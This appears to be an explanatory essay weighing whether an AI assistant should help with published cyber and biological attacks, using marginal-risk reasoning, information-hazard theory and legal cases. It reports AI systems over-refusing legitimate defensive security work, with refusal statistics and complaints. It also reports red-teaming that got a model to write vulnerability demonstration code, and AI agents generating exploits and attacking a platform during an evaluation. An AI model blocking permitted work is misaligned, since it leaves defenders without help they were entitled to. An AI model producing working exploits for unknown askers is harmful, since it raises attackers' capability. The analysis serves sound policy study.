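# Should an AI assistant help carry out an attack because it has already been published?

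## What the argument claims and what an assistant can do with a published attack

Security researchers and biologists regularly publish methods that could do harm, mostly so that others can defend against them. A *published attack* is a method of causing harm that someone has described openly, in a paper, talk, security advisory or code repository. People who ask an AI assistant for help with one often argue that the assistant changes nothing by helping, because the method is already public. They make this argument about software exploits and about hazardous biology, where far more is at stake. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted growing evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks in the *International AI Safety Report*. They also noted that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices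 seeking biological weapons.

A user might paste in a security advisory for a common piece of server software. The advisory has a CVE number (which identifies an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities), a list of affected versions, two paragraphs on the flaw and a link to the patch. Without giving a reason, the user asks for working exploit code, meaning a program that uses the flaw to break into a machine still running an old version. They may look after two hundred servers and want to know which are really exposed, or they may want to break into somebody else's.

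Current systems can do this sort of work. In *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, Riley (2026) reports Google's claim that an AI framework produced exploits from security patches with no human in the loop. According to statistics in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation.

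### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the user's case for getting the code is this:

1. The attack is public.
2. Whoever wants the attack can get it without the assistant.
3. So the assistant's help adds no harm.
4. Help that adds no harm is permitted.
5. So the help is permitted.

Steps 1 and 2 are factual premises, and step 3 is a factual conclusion drawn from them. Step 4 is the moral premise. It is easy to leave unstated because it sounds obvious, but some people reject it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's Claude models should behave, discusses a request for step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases at home. Anthropic writes that even if the user could find the instructions elsewhere, for Claude to hand them over without hesitation "isn't in line with its character". This is an objection to step 4, so showing that the instructions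 are easy to find would not answer it.

The factual part of the argument is weakest in its use of the word "attack", which can change meaning between steps 1 and 2. In the example, a description is public, but the user wants a program. Step 3 follows only if people can already get the program or can produce it from the description without difficulty. The user's request is weak evidence against this, since people often ask assistants for things they could have looked up.

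### Kinds of help

An assistant can do at least eight different things with the advisory. In rough order of how far each goes beyond the published text, they are:

1. **Naming the source.** The assistant gives the CVE number, or the title of the paper or talk.
2. **Summarizing it.** The user gets the same content, shorter or in plainer words.
3. **Explaining why the attack works**, for instance what mistake the programmers made and what it lets an intruder do.
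4. **Filling gaps.** Authors leave steps out, sometimes on purpose and sometimes because every specialist knows them. The assistant supplies them.
5. **Writing code** that carries out the method.
6. **Adapting it to a target**, such as one version of the software in one configuration.
7. **Debugging.** The user reports that the code fails, and the assistant works out why.
8. **Running it.** An assistant that can operate a computer launches the attack itself.

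Naming or summarizing an attack adds nothing to the published source. Explaining it is harder to classify, because an explanation can contain only textbook material or can include the one insight that was deliberately left out of the advisory. When the assistant writes code or goes further, it *operationalizes* the attack, meaning it turns a description into something that works. In biology, the equivalent is a complete procedure that fits the user's circumstances, though the last step usually still requires a laboratory and someone to work in it.

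The order is only a rough guide to danger. For example, correcting one line of a program that almost works can help an attacker more than an hour of explanation would.

Developers already draw lines along this range. In a 2026 post on the cyber safeguards of its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic sorted requests into four categories. High-level descriptions, questions about historical vulnerabilities and the repair of already identified flaws all count as benign. Exploit development counts as high-risk *dual-use* work (work with both legitimate and harmful uses), and the company expects to block it until it has better ways of limiting access to people it can trust. It blocks the automatic generation of exploits because attackers can sometimes build them from public vulnerability reports or patches. That reason closely fits the opening request, since it treats the report's being public as part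 of the problem.

Who is asking also matters. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which as of October 2026 covers its recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, anyone may use the generally available models to review code or patch known issues. An individual researcher who passes an identity check can get a tier that covers triaging and validating vulnerabilities. Exploit development requires the next tier up, which only organizations can apply for. So a lone user with the advisory could get help fixing the flaw without applying, but could not get approval to develop an exploit.

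### Degrees of being public

Step 1 also comes in degrees, and the security profession has, or had, a scale for them. The scale is a component of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and is documented in *Exploit Maturity*, a page by CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of software vulnerabilities. An older version has four grades, which correspond roughly to kinds of publication as follows.

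| What is public | What an attacker still has to do | Older CVSS grade |
|---|---|---|
| A bare idea: there is a flaw of this type in this product | Find the flaw, work out a method, write the code | Unproven |
| A full method in words | Write the code and make it work | Unproven |
| Partial code | Modify it, perhaps heavily and with skill | Proof-of-Concept |
| A finished tool | Point it at a target | Functional or High |

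A *proof-of-concept exploit* is code that shows a vulnerability can be used, but it may not be ready to use in an attack. CERT/CC says code at this grade may need "substantial modification by a skilled attacker". Code at the next grade up works in most situations where the vulnerability exists. Getting from the first grade to the second takes skilled labor, which is what the user in the example wants from the assistant. Somebody who pointed to a public proof of concept and said "it's already out there" would be right about the code, but that labor would still need to be done.

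The current version of the scale is less useful here because it no longer separates code that barely runs from code that runs nearly everywhere. It has three grades (Unreported, Proof-of-Concept and Attacked), and a vulnerability gets the top one if anybody has reported attacks on it or if toolkits that simplify the attack exist, publicly or privately. These grades help a defender decide what to patch first.

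Both versions also leave out how easy the material is to find. A published exploit may be in a toolkit that every penetration tester has installed, or in the appendix of a conference paper that forty people have read. Naming the source is the mildest kind of help, but in the second case it might be the most valuable help an assistant could give an attacker, because it picks out the dangerous item from thousands of harmless ones. The risk created by pointing out which known idea or fact is dangerous is called an *attention hazard*.

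AI agents are also making a bare idea, the top row of the table, more valuable to an attacker. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quoted a programmer whose own agents found an exploit before the public patch came out, when he knew only roughly what the flaw was about. Schneier's summary is that a mere rumor is enough. Only the rumor was public, however, and the agent had to work out the exploit from it. The example is therefore weak support for the user's argument, even though secrecy evidently protects less than it did.

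### What help adds

Whether step 3 is true depends on a comparison with the *baseline*, the situation without the help. *Marginal risk* is the risk that a model or an answer adds to a stated baseline. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) used the term in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They asked how much these models raise the risk of misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. Where an open model provides biological information that is also on Wikipedia, they say, it simply duplicates an existing risk. Step 3 is most convincing in cases like this, where a model repeats existing text.

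*Uplift* is the increase in a person's ability to do something that comes from a given source of help. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word as a main label, partly because it presupposes an improvement that experiments do not always find, and partly because two research communities use it for different questions. Safety researchers tend to have risk in mind, while researchers on human performance mean any measurable gain. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, narrow it to *harmful capability uplift*, the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. They call for measuring it under at least three conditions: people with ordinary resources such as web search, the AI alone, and people with the AI. They object that red-teaming, in which testers try to draw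 harmful output from a model, generally stops once the output appears, without testing whether a user could do anything with it.

Baselines change over time, and people dispute which one to use. Anthropic's post on Fable 5 illustrates the change with Log4Shell, a notorious vulnerability from 2021. If someone had bypassed a model's safeguards and used it to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, when by assumption no other tool could, the gain to attackers would have been serious. The same discovery today scores zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. But the example is about finding a flaw, so it does not show that help with exploiting one on an unpatched machine also scores zero.

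With these terms the argument fits into one line. The expected added harm of answering a request is the share of askers who are malicious, times the difference that help makes to their chance of success, times the severity of a success:

$$\Delta H = m \,(p_1 - p_0)\, S$$

Here $m$ is the malicious share, $p_0$ is a malicious asker's chance of success at the baseline, $p_1$ is the chance with help, and $S$ is the harm from one success. Steps 1 to 3 amount to the claim that the middle term is zero, which would make the product zero however large the other two terms are.

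*Claude's Constitution* lists similar quantities among the things that Claude should weigh: the probability of harm, the counterfactual impact (where the example is "freely available information") and the severity. It also suggests imagining that 1,000 different users send the same message, on the grounds that a model's way of answering a message works more like a policy than like a single choice. The exercise is easy to run on the advisory. **All the numbers that follow are invented.**

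Suppose 1,000 people send the request and 10 of them are malicious. If the assistant refuses everyone, 2 of the 10 succeed anyway. If it helps everyone, 5 succeed. Then $m = 0.01$, $p_0 = 0.2$ and $p_1 = 0.5$, so

$$\Delta H = 0.01 \times (0.5 - 0.2) \times S = 0.003\,S$$

per request, or $3S$ over the thousand: three more successful attacks. "Whoever wants it can get it" is true of two of the ten. Another five fail whatever the assistant does. All of the added harm comes from the remaining three, who could read the advisory but could not make it work.

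The other 990 askers mean no harm. If help is worth $b$ to each of them on average, helping everyone does more good than harm when $990\,b > 3S$, or when a successful attack does less than 330 times as much harm as helping one of these askers does good. If $b$ is $200 of an administrator's time, the break-even point is an attack that costs its victim $66,000. The cost of a defaced hobby website is well below that, unlike the cost to a hospital of losing its records for a week.

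The quantity $b$ is marginal too. If the exploit were so easy to get that help made no difference to the ten, help might make little difference to the 990 either. The user's argument requires help to be useful to honest people but not to attackers. This could be true if help saved everyone an afternoon that a determined attacker would have spent anyway. But that depends on how determined attackers are, which the advisory's publication does not establish.

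The formula uses a difference, while Vaccaro and colleagues propose a ratio, performance with AI divided by performance without it. The difference is the right measure for deciding whether to answer a request, because the same ratio can correspond to very different amounts of added harm. In the invented example the ratio is 2.5. It would also be 2.5 if help raised the chance of success from 20 in a million to 50 in a million, but the added harm would be ten thousand times smaller. Vaccaro and colleagues choose the ratio because it allows comparison between very different tasks, and because it flags users who go from no chance to some chance, for whom it becomes infinite.

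Assigning each person a single chance of success is also too simple. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model the yearly damage from a type of cyberattack with four factors: how many actors try it, how often each one tries, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. They estimate each factor at a baseline with little or no AI and again with AI. Help can raise the probability of success (efficacy uplift), increase the number of attacks (volume uplift) or bring larger or better-defended victims within reach (target uplift). In their tentative results for nine scenarios, all four factors contributed and none dominated, though they advise against basing decisions on the exact figures yet.

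This matters particularly for published attacks. If the assistant's help leaves the ten malicious askers' chance of success unchanged at 20% per attempt, but ready code lets each of them try three targets instead of one, expected successes rise from two to six. The harm would triple, even though the user could truthfully say that the assistant had not made any single attack more likely to work.

The more severe the possible harm, the closer to zero the middle term has to be. Anthropic accepts that some tasks are dangerous enough to decline even if only one user in a million could use them to cause harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an answer raises that one person's chance of causing an outbreak that kills 100,000 people by one percentage point. Answering all million requests would then cause an expected 1,000 deaths. An estimate that help adds "roughly nothing" is good enough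 for a flaw in a photo gallery plugin, but for a pathogen one would have to know how far off that estimate could be.

### Three positions

People who accept the argument hold that **an assistant may explain and implement an attack once it is public**, because refusing stops almost no attackers and hurts everybody else. Their opponents hold that **publication settles little about whether to help**, because what an answer adds depends on the kind of help, the asker and the possible damage, and a public description determines none of these. A middle position is that **an assistant may repeat what is public but may not add to it**.

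OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which outlines how the company intends its models to behave, takes a position similar to the middle one. Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, says that information hazards (true information whose spread may cause harm or enable someone to cause it) are restricted content, which a model should not generate. Under the *transformation exception*, a model may still translate, summarize or reformat restricted text that the user supplies. If the advisory counted as restricted text, the model could summarize it for a user who pasted it in, but should not write the exploit.

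## The case that public availability licenses help

Much of the case for helping with published attacks comes from people who defend computer systems for a living. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, for easy ways to make their own product more secure. Claude Code found a flaw with a one-line fix, and then Anthropic's safeguards stopped the work. Much like the administrator with two hundred servers, the engineer also has to know, when a popular exploit affects software they run, whether "public proof-of-concept snippets can be adapted and used maliciously against my services".

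### Attackers who need no help

An attacker who can read an advisory and write code does not need an assistant, and one who wants one anyway can download an open-weight model with its refusals removed. techtipsy concludes: "Bad actors reach their goals with or without your 'safe' models." If so, refusals stop only people who would have followed the rules anyway.

Security leaders used this argument against US export controls in June 2026. Amazon researchers had got Claude Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the controls (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026), arguing that other leading models had the same issue (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend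 Anthropic's banned model*, 2026).

Anthropic's tests supported them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it wanted the controls lifted. The letter was also about withdrawing whole models, not refusing particular requests. Still, keeping this demonstration from Fable 5's users would have done little to stop anyone with access to the other models.

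The argument leaves out attackers who are determined but unskilled. Step 3 requires that anyone who asks could carry out the attack, which is a stronger claim than that a determined expert could. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier explains how people became able to carry out attacks without having the skill themselves. Breaking into a system used to take skill. Then "script kiddies", who understood little about computers, began running tools that other people had written, and the number of potential attackers grew. AI models are now widening the gap between skill and ability much faster. Schneier adds that any doctor could explain how to poison someone untraceably, but that murderous doctors are rare because their long training also instills a moral code. People who get the ability from a machine don't go through that training.

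In the invented example, techtipsy is right about the two attackers who succeed anyway, but not about the three who need the assistant.

Schneier, however, does not expect guardrails to hold in the long run. He claims that smaller open models, especially when used in groups, are already as good as the leading companies' models, and that people will share them as they shared hacking tools. Unskilled attackers would then have help even if one assistant refused. Whether that would excuse the assistant for helping is a separate moral question. Anthropic says its Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. Both claims may be true of different tasks. Every model Anthropic tested could carry out the demonstration in Amazon's report, but perhaps only the strongest could turn a harder published flaw into a working exploit.

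### What refusals cost defenders

Refusals also affect honest askers, who outnumber attackers 99 to 1 in the invented example. An honest asker may want an exploit to check whether a flaw is dangerous. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, says in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian article on how often AI refuses security work, that it is almost impossible to confirm this without trying to reproduce the flaw. An apparent vulnerability may be unreachable in practice, or may depend on a rare configuration. After patching the flaw, a defender can run the same attack to test the patch. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, founder Katie Moussouris calls this loop of finding, fixing and testing the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defense. She argues that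 developers cannot remove the capability without making models worse at fixing bugs.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of how often models refuse to help defenders. It analyzes 2,390 single-turn conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was therefore legitimate, but the models refused 291 of them.

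| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama-3.3-70B | 6.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such words | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorization | 21.8% |
| Without one | 11.6% |

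Surprisingly, the last two rows show that students who said they were on the defending team, or that the competition was sanctioned, were refused more often than students who gave no explanation. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to treat such statements as a trick, since attackers also claim to be authorized. When the researchers rephrased the refused requests without the statement, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Part of that fall could be chance, because they rephrased only refused requests, and a model sometimes answers a request it previously refused even when the wording is the same.

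Some of the more striking figures are based on few cases. The reported percentages imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained the suspicious words, and that these account for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals. Campbell and colleagues also report a 50% refusal rate for requests that had both the suspicious words and a statement of authorization, but there can have been only about ten such requests. Vocabulary is therefore a small part of the problem. A classifier given a numerical representation of each request's meaning predicted refusals well (0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), while one given only the suspicious words and the authorization statements scored 0.57. The refusals seem to have depended on a request's general resemblance to an attack.

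The three models date from 2024. Campbell and colleagues counted vague answers as well as outright refusals, and detected both by matching patterns in the text. The refusal rate also doesn't measure how much is lost when a model refuses. A student can rephrase the question, but the researchers point out that an autonomous agent may fail silently and leave the system exposed.

For 2026 models, the evidence is mostly complaints. In *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force, a security research team, said that Fable 5 "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", and gave reading a blog post as an example. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO, a trade publication, that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine incident response and forensic work to a weaker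 model. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that figure covers all users, most of whom never mention security, so the rate among people like Lee could still be very high. An earlier model drew similar complaints. In April 2026, Claude Code users filed more than 30 reports of benign content being flagged as a violation, including cybersecurity lab exercises, according to SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*.

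The best-documented case is an intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack by a swarm of AI agents in July 2026. Staff wanted to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models they tried first blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours what they say would usually take days. Hugging Face adds that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". At the time, it did not know whose agents had attacked it. They were OpenAI's, taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, which the evaluation group METR investigated in August 2026. The case therefore shows that refusals can hinder a defender, but it is not an example of criminals turning to unrestricted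 models.

Anthropic screens requests with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect possible misuse. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, it says it deliberately set them to block some requests that it knows are likely benign. It made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After Amazon's report, it added a classifier that flags harmless coding and debugging even more often.

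The margin was even wider in biology. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, including everyday questions about health. An update in August cut the number of biology requests that go to a weaker model by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked, so Fable 5 is still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

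These complaints support the position less than their number suggests, because most concern requests that hardly anybody in the debate wants refused. Someone who thinks an assistant should never write an exploit can still want it to read a blog post, fix a bug or analyze the logs of a break-in. Better screening would resolve these complaints, and screening does seem to be improving. Before the August update, Anthropic had already cut false positives tenfold in its filters for weapons-related requests, by its own account in CyberScoop.

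Better screening would not help techtipsy or Anley, because they need the same thing an attacker needs. Their requests can match an attacker's word for word, so an assistant can only tell them apart by knowing who is asking. Companies do give verified users more access, though techtipsy objects to waiting several business days and handing over a passport for "approval to appropriately protect your own service". Refusing these users does harm that is hard to avoid, and it has to be weighed against the harm that answering would add. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to do this. It scores a request on its defensive benefit and on how often legitimate users would make it, but also on how much the answer contributes to an attack and how risky that attack is. A large number of honest users can outweigh a small added harm.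 In biology, Anthropic thinks the added harm is large. It says Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else", which directly contradicts step 2.

### Open knowledge of attacks

The security profession also objects to secrecy on principle, and this objection is older than computers. Johnson's *Exposing the Fallacies of Security by Obscurity* (2017) traces it to about 1853 and the weaknesses of locks and safes. An 1853 treatise on locks, which Charles Tomlinson edited from the papers of the lockmaker A. C. Hobbs, defended open discussion of lock-picking on the grounds that burglars already knew more about it than the book could teach them.

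Thirty years later Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, gave cryptographers a stricter rule in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883). **Kerckhoffs's principle** holds that a cipher system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can change a key in minutes, but it cannot easily replace a system that thousands of soldiers use. Designers should therefore assume the method will leak and rely only on the key for secrecy. If they do, publishing the method does little harm, and outsiders who study it may find mistakes.

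**Full disclosure**, the practice of making the details of software vulnerabilities public, reflects a similar attitude. It has always had opponents. In 2001 Scott Culp, manager of Microsoft's security response center, called it "information anarchy" and accused researchers of arming hackers, as Schneier recounts in his reply, *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001).

Schneier's fullest defense of publishing vulnerabilities is a 2007 essay, *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*. He argues that a vulnerability mostly hurts a program's users, so the maker has little financial reason to fix it. When researchers reported flaws privately, companies ignored them and sometimes threatened to sue. When researchers announced a flaw but withheld the details, companies called it theoretical. Companies began to fix flaws, Schneier says, only after researchers published everything.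 "Responsible disclosure", where the researcher gives the company time to fix the flaw before publishing, works in his view only because the threat of full disclosure remains.

He concedes that criminals learn the details at the same time as everyone else, unless they knew already, but thinks the benefits usually far outweigh this. Securosis' *The 3 Dirty Little Secrets of Disclosure* urges supporters of full disclosure to admit that it "helps script kiddies break into grandma's computer", but still defends the practice.

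The case for openness in security does not carry over well to an assistant writing the exploit. Full disclosure works by putting public pressure on a software company, but in the opening example the company has already released a patch. The assistant's answer would also go to one person in private, so it would not embarrass the company or warn other users. Kerckhoffs's principle carries over even less well. Under it, designers should assume that an attacker is capable, but that does not justify helping someone become a capable attacker.

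Part of the doctrine also applies to AI assistants. Schneier writes that secrecy "prevents people from accurately assessing their own risk", and an assistant that will not explain a published flaw has the same effect on its users. A supporter could add that administrators, like software companies, put off fixing flaws that look theoretical, and that a working exploit on their own test machine would persuade them to act. That is a good reason to give exploits to administrators, but it does not settle what the assistant should do when it cannot tell who is asking.

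### The library comparison

A public library lends a chemistry textbook without asking why the reader wants it. If people come to use assistants as they once used libraries, an assistant that withholds what is in the textbook is censoring public knowledge, and a private company is deciding what to withhold. OpenAI shows some sympathy with this argument in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), where it endorses "intellectual freedom" and says that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion.

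Models sometimes refuse to discuss public facts. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) gave four models 340 safe prompts that contained alarming words and graded the answers by hand. Full and partial refusals together ranged from 3.9% for DeepSeek-R1 to 27.4% for Qwen2-VL. (The paper's text gives 57.2% for Qwen2-VL, but that is its rate on role-play prompts alone.) Qwen2-VL refused 48% of the questions about historical events, such as the consequences of the Srebrenica massacre. But none of the four models refused any of the 25 requests for definitions, one of which asked for a textbook fact about a weapon, the chemical composition of the nerve agent sarin.

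The comparison works less well for exploits. Removing a book from a library deprives readers of it, but the advisory is still available when an assistant declines to write code. Librarians also do not write chapters that an author left out or help readers get an experiment working. OpenAI itself does not treat everything in print as acceptable to provide, since the same announcement says that a model should never give detailed instructions for building a bomb and makes no exception for instructions that are already in a book.

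The objection is therefore strongest when an assistant refuses to name, summarize or explain a public source. Palmiotti's blog post is a fair example, since the safeguards there hindered a reader's use of a published text.

### Which requests it covers

The argument is strongest for explanations of widely taught material, such as how a common type of programming error lets an intruder in, why a notorious flaw from ten years ago worked, or what a nerve agent does to the body. Any student can get these from a course or a textbook, so a malicious asker gains almost nothing, and a refusal mostly hurts people who are trying to learn. The argument does not apply to an explanation that supplies a detail deliberately left out of the published work.

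Public availability licenses writing attack code only if the code gives malicious users nothing they could not easily get themselves. That may well be true when a finished, reliable tool is already in common use. When only an advisory and a patch are public, it depends on how much of the remaining work a model can do, which has to be measured.

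## The case that public availability settles little

People who think publication settles little can still accept that repeating a public attack is usually safer than revealing a secret one. An attack is public if a description of it exists where people can look, but an attacker still has to find that description, recognize it as useful and manage the remaining work.

### Attention to known facts

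In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted the risks of true information partly by what one person conveys to another. Four of his categories are relevant to published attacks.

| Hazard | What creates the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | Specific data | The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen |
| Idea hazard | A general idea, even without details | The news that a certain weapon is possible |
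| Attention hazard | Attention to an especially potent idea or fact, even a known one | Public debate about which attack a country fears most |
| Template hazard | A model that others can imitate | A rival firm's way of organizing its work, or a bad role model |

Publication reduces the added risk of repeating information more for data and idea hazards than for attention hazards. If a sequence is in a database that anyone can search, one more copy adds little risk. But there are countless ways to do harm, and an adversary, Bostrom writes, "faces a vast search task" in finding the one most likely to work. Whoever points out the best candidates does part of that search for the adversary.

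An invented example shows how much an assistant can help by pointing to the right published flaw. Suppose a type of software has 1,000 published flaws, 10 of them would let an attacker into a particular network, and each takes a day to try. An attacker who tries them in random order will need 91 days on average to find one that works, and one who gives up after 30 days has about a 26% chance of finding one. If an assistant names one of the ten, the same attacker gets in on the first day, so the help raises the chance of success from about 26% to 100% even though every flaw was already public.

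How much an attention hazard matters depends heavily on how long it takes to test each candidate. If an attacker's software could test 1,000 candidate flaws overnight, knowing which one works would save only a night. In biology a single attempt can take months, so attention hazards should matter more there.

Some evidence suggests that public worry about weapons has drawn attackers' attention to them. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes a 1999 message by Ayman al-Zawahiri, one of the founders of al-Qaeda's weapons program. He wrote that the group became aware of such weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly worrying aloud about how easy they were to make. George Tenet, a former CIA director, instead traced the group's interest to a Japanese cult's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Al-Qaeda's effort failed,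 so even if public worry prompted it, that worry did not give the group the ability to succeed.

### How the danger depends on the attacker

Lewis, Millett and colleagues argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018) that judging how hazardous a piece of information is requires asking who might misuse it. A rogue state may be able to use information that is useless to a terrorist without the necessary money, equipment or *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that written instructions do not convey. By contrast, a single person might be able to exploit a flaw in a banking program.

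Attackers also differ in what they can discover for themselves. If the likely attackers are few and highly sophisticated, Lewis and colleagues think that people can share easily discovered hazards widely, because the attackers probably know about them already and defenders may benefit. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, publicizing even an easily discovered hazard can be risky, because many of them would never have found it on their own.

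Suppose, with invented numbers, that five expert groups each have a 95% chance of working out an attack, and an assistant's explanation raises it to 96%. The explanation adds 0.05 expected successes. If 500 novices each have a 1% chance and the same explanation raises it to 5%, it adds 20 expected successes. An expert would correctly describe the information as easy to find in both cases, but an assistant open to the general public has to plan for the novices.

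Even a plain-language summary can remove a hurdle for a novice, though it adds no facts to the source. Lewis and colleagues count obscurity as a possible, if unreliable, protection, which scientists can create by not pointing out how someone could misuse a discovery or by writing in jargon that other professionals understand. They warn that this protection may not survive if the scientific literature becomes more accessible. An assistant can make a paper more accessible in seconds.

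### The missing piece

Many attacks require several pieces of information. According to Lewis and colleagues, a piece is less hazardous the more of the other pieces remain unknown, and the pieces that are hardest to discover are the most hazardous. A simple model shows why. Suppose an attacker needs $n$ pieces and would get piece $i$ without help with probability $q_i$, independently of the others. The chance of getting all of them is $q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n$. If an assistant supplies piece $i$, its probability rises to 1, and the attacker's chance rises by

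$$\Delta p_i = (1 - q_i)\prod_{j \neq i} q_j$$

Suppose an attack needs three pieces, and the attacker's chances of getting them without help are 90%, 90% and 1%. The chance of getting all three is 0.81%. An assistant that supplies one of the easy pieces raises this to 0.9%, while one that supplies the hard piece raises it to 81%, an increase almost 900 times as large. But if the attack also needs a fourth piece that is just as hard to get, supplying one of the two hard pieces adds less than one percentage point.

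In this model, publication can count against helping. A public advisory brings the probability that an attacker knows about the flaw close to 1. If most attackers still lack working code, the advisory makes the code more dangerous, because the code now completes an attack. The user in the opening example offers the advisory as a reason to write the code. The user is right if the code is easy to write, because $1 - q_i$ is then close to zero, but if the code is hard to write, the advisory is a reason for caution.

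Lewis and colleagues note that the hardest piece may also be tacit knowledge of a technique rather than an experimental result, and an assistant may be unable to put such knowledge into words. They also think information is particularly hazardous when it can substitute for another resource that attackers lack. For instance, an assistant that debugs a program can take the place of a specialist whom the attacker could not afford or trust.

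Availability is still relevant. Lewis and colleagues say that, to count as highly risky, information should provide a significant capacity for harm "over what is already widely available". Step 3 of the user's argument also makes a comparison with a baseline, but Lewis and colleagues make it separately for each piece of information and each kind of attacker.

### Assembling public facts

The pieces of an attack can all be public while the attack itself is not, because nobody has put them together. In intelligence work and national security law, the **mosaic theory** holds that items of little or no use alone can become significant in combination. In an abstract that appears in Free Government Information's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"*, David Pozen describes the combination as worth more than the sum of its parts.

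American law recognizes something similar for personal information. In *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), a CBS reporter and a press group sought the public-record parts of the FBI's summary of one man's criminal history under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government records. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a lower court's view that the man had little privacy left to protect in events already on record. It saw a "vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerized summary in one place. The scattered records had what the government called "practical obscurity", which releasing the summary would have ended.

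The Court also reasoned that if the information had been freely available, nobody would have needed the Act to get it. This reasoning applies less well to requests made to an assistant, because people often ask assistants for things they could easily look up but rarely go to court for them.

The case also concerned criminal records, not weapons. A criminal record can harm its subject as soon as somebody reads it, whereas a description of an attack does harm only if somebody carries out the attack. But the point about the effort of searching still applies, because an assistant that has absorbed a large part of the public literature is much more like the FBI's computer than a county archive.

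Ten years earlier, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), federal judge Robert Warren barred a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing the technical parts of an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The magazine had said that the article, by the freelance writer Howard Morland, contained only what any diligent seeker could find. The government had argued that it could censor even public information if, "when drawn together, synthesized and collated", it threatened immediate and irreparable harm.

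Warren thought the article could help a medium-sized country "by-pass blind alleys", although he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and a team of scientists. As an example of a blind alley, he cited an elementary point that French physicists overlooked in the late 1930s and that no other physicist noticed for about a year. Morland had needed expertise to separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones, and to ask the right questions or guess correctly.

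But Warren also found that some of the article's vital concepts were not public, which makes the case weaker support for the argument from compilation. In June the magazine asked him to lift the order, partly because documents containing the secret had been on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos for several years. Warren refused, ruling that the government had declassified the documents by mistake and that this had not legally put them in the public domain. He could not tell whether any foreign scientist or spy had read them.

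That ruling is a poor guide to what an assistant's answer adds, because a foreign scientist who had read the documents would have known the secret whatever their legal status. Warren's treatment of the press coverage is more useful. He distinguished published speculation that touched on some of the right ideas from an accurate, detailed account of all of them. Public writing about an attack often mixes correct claims with wrong ones. An assistant that confirms which claims are correct gives the reader something the sources did not, even if it describes nothing new.

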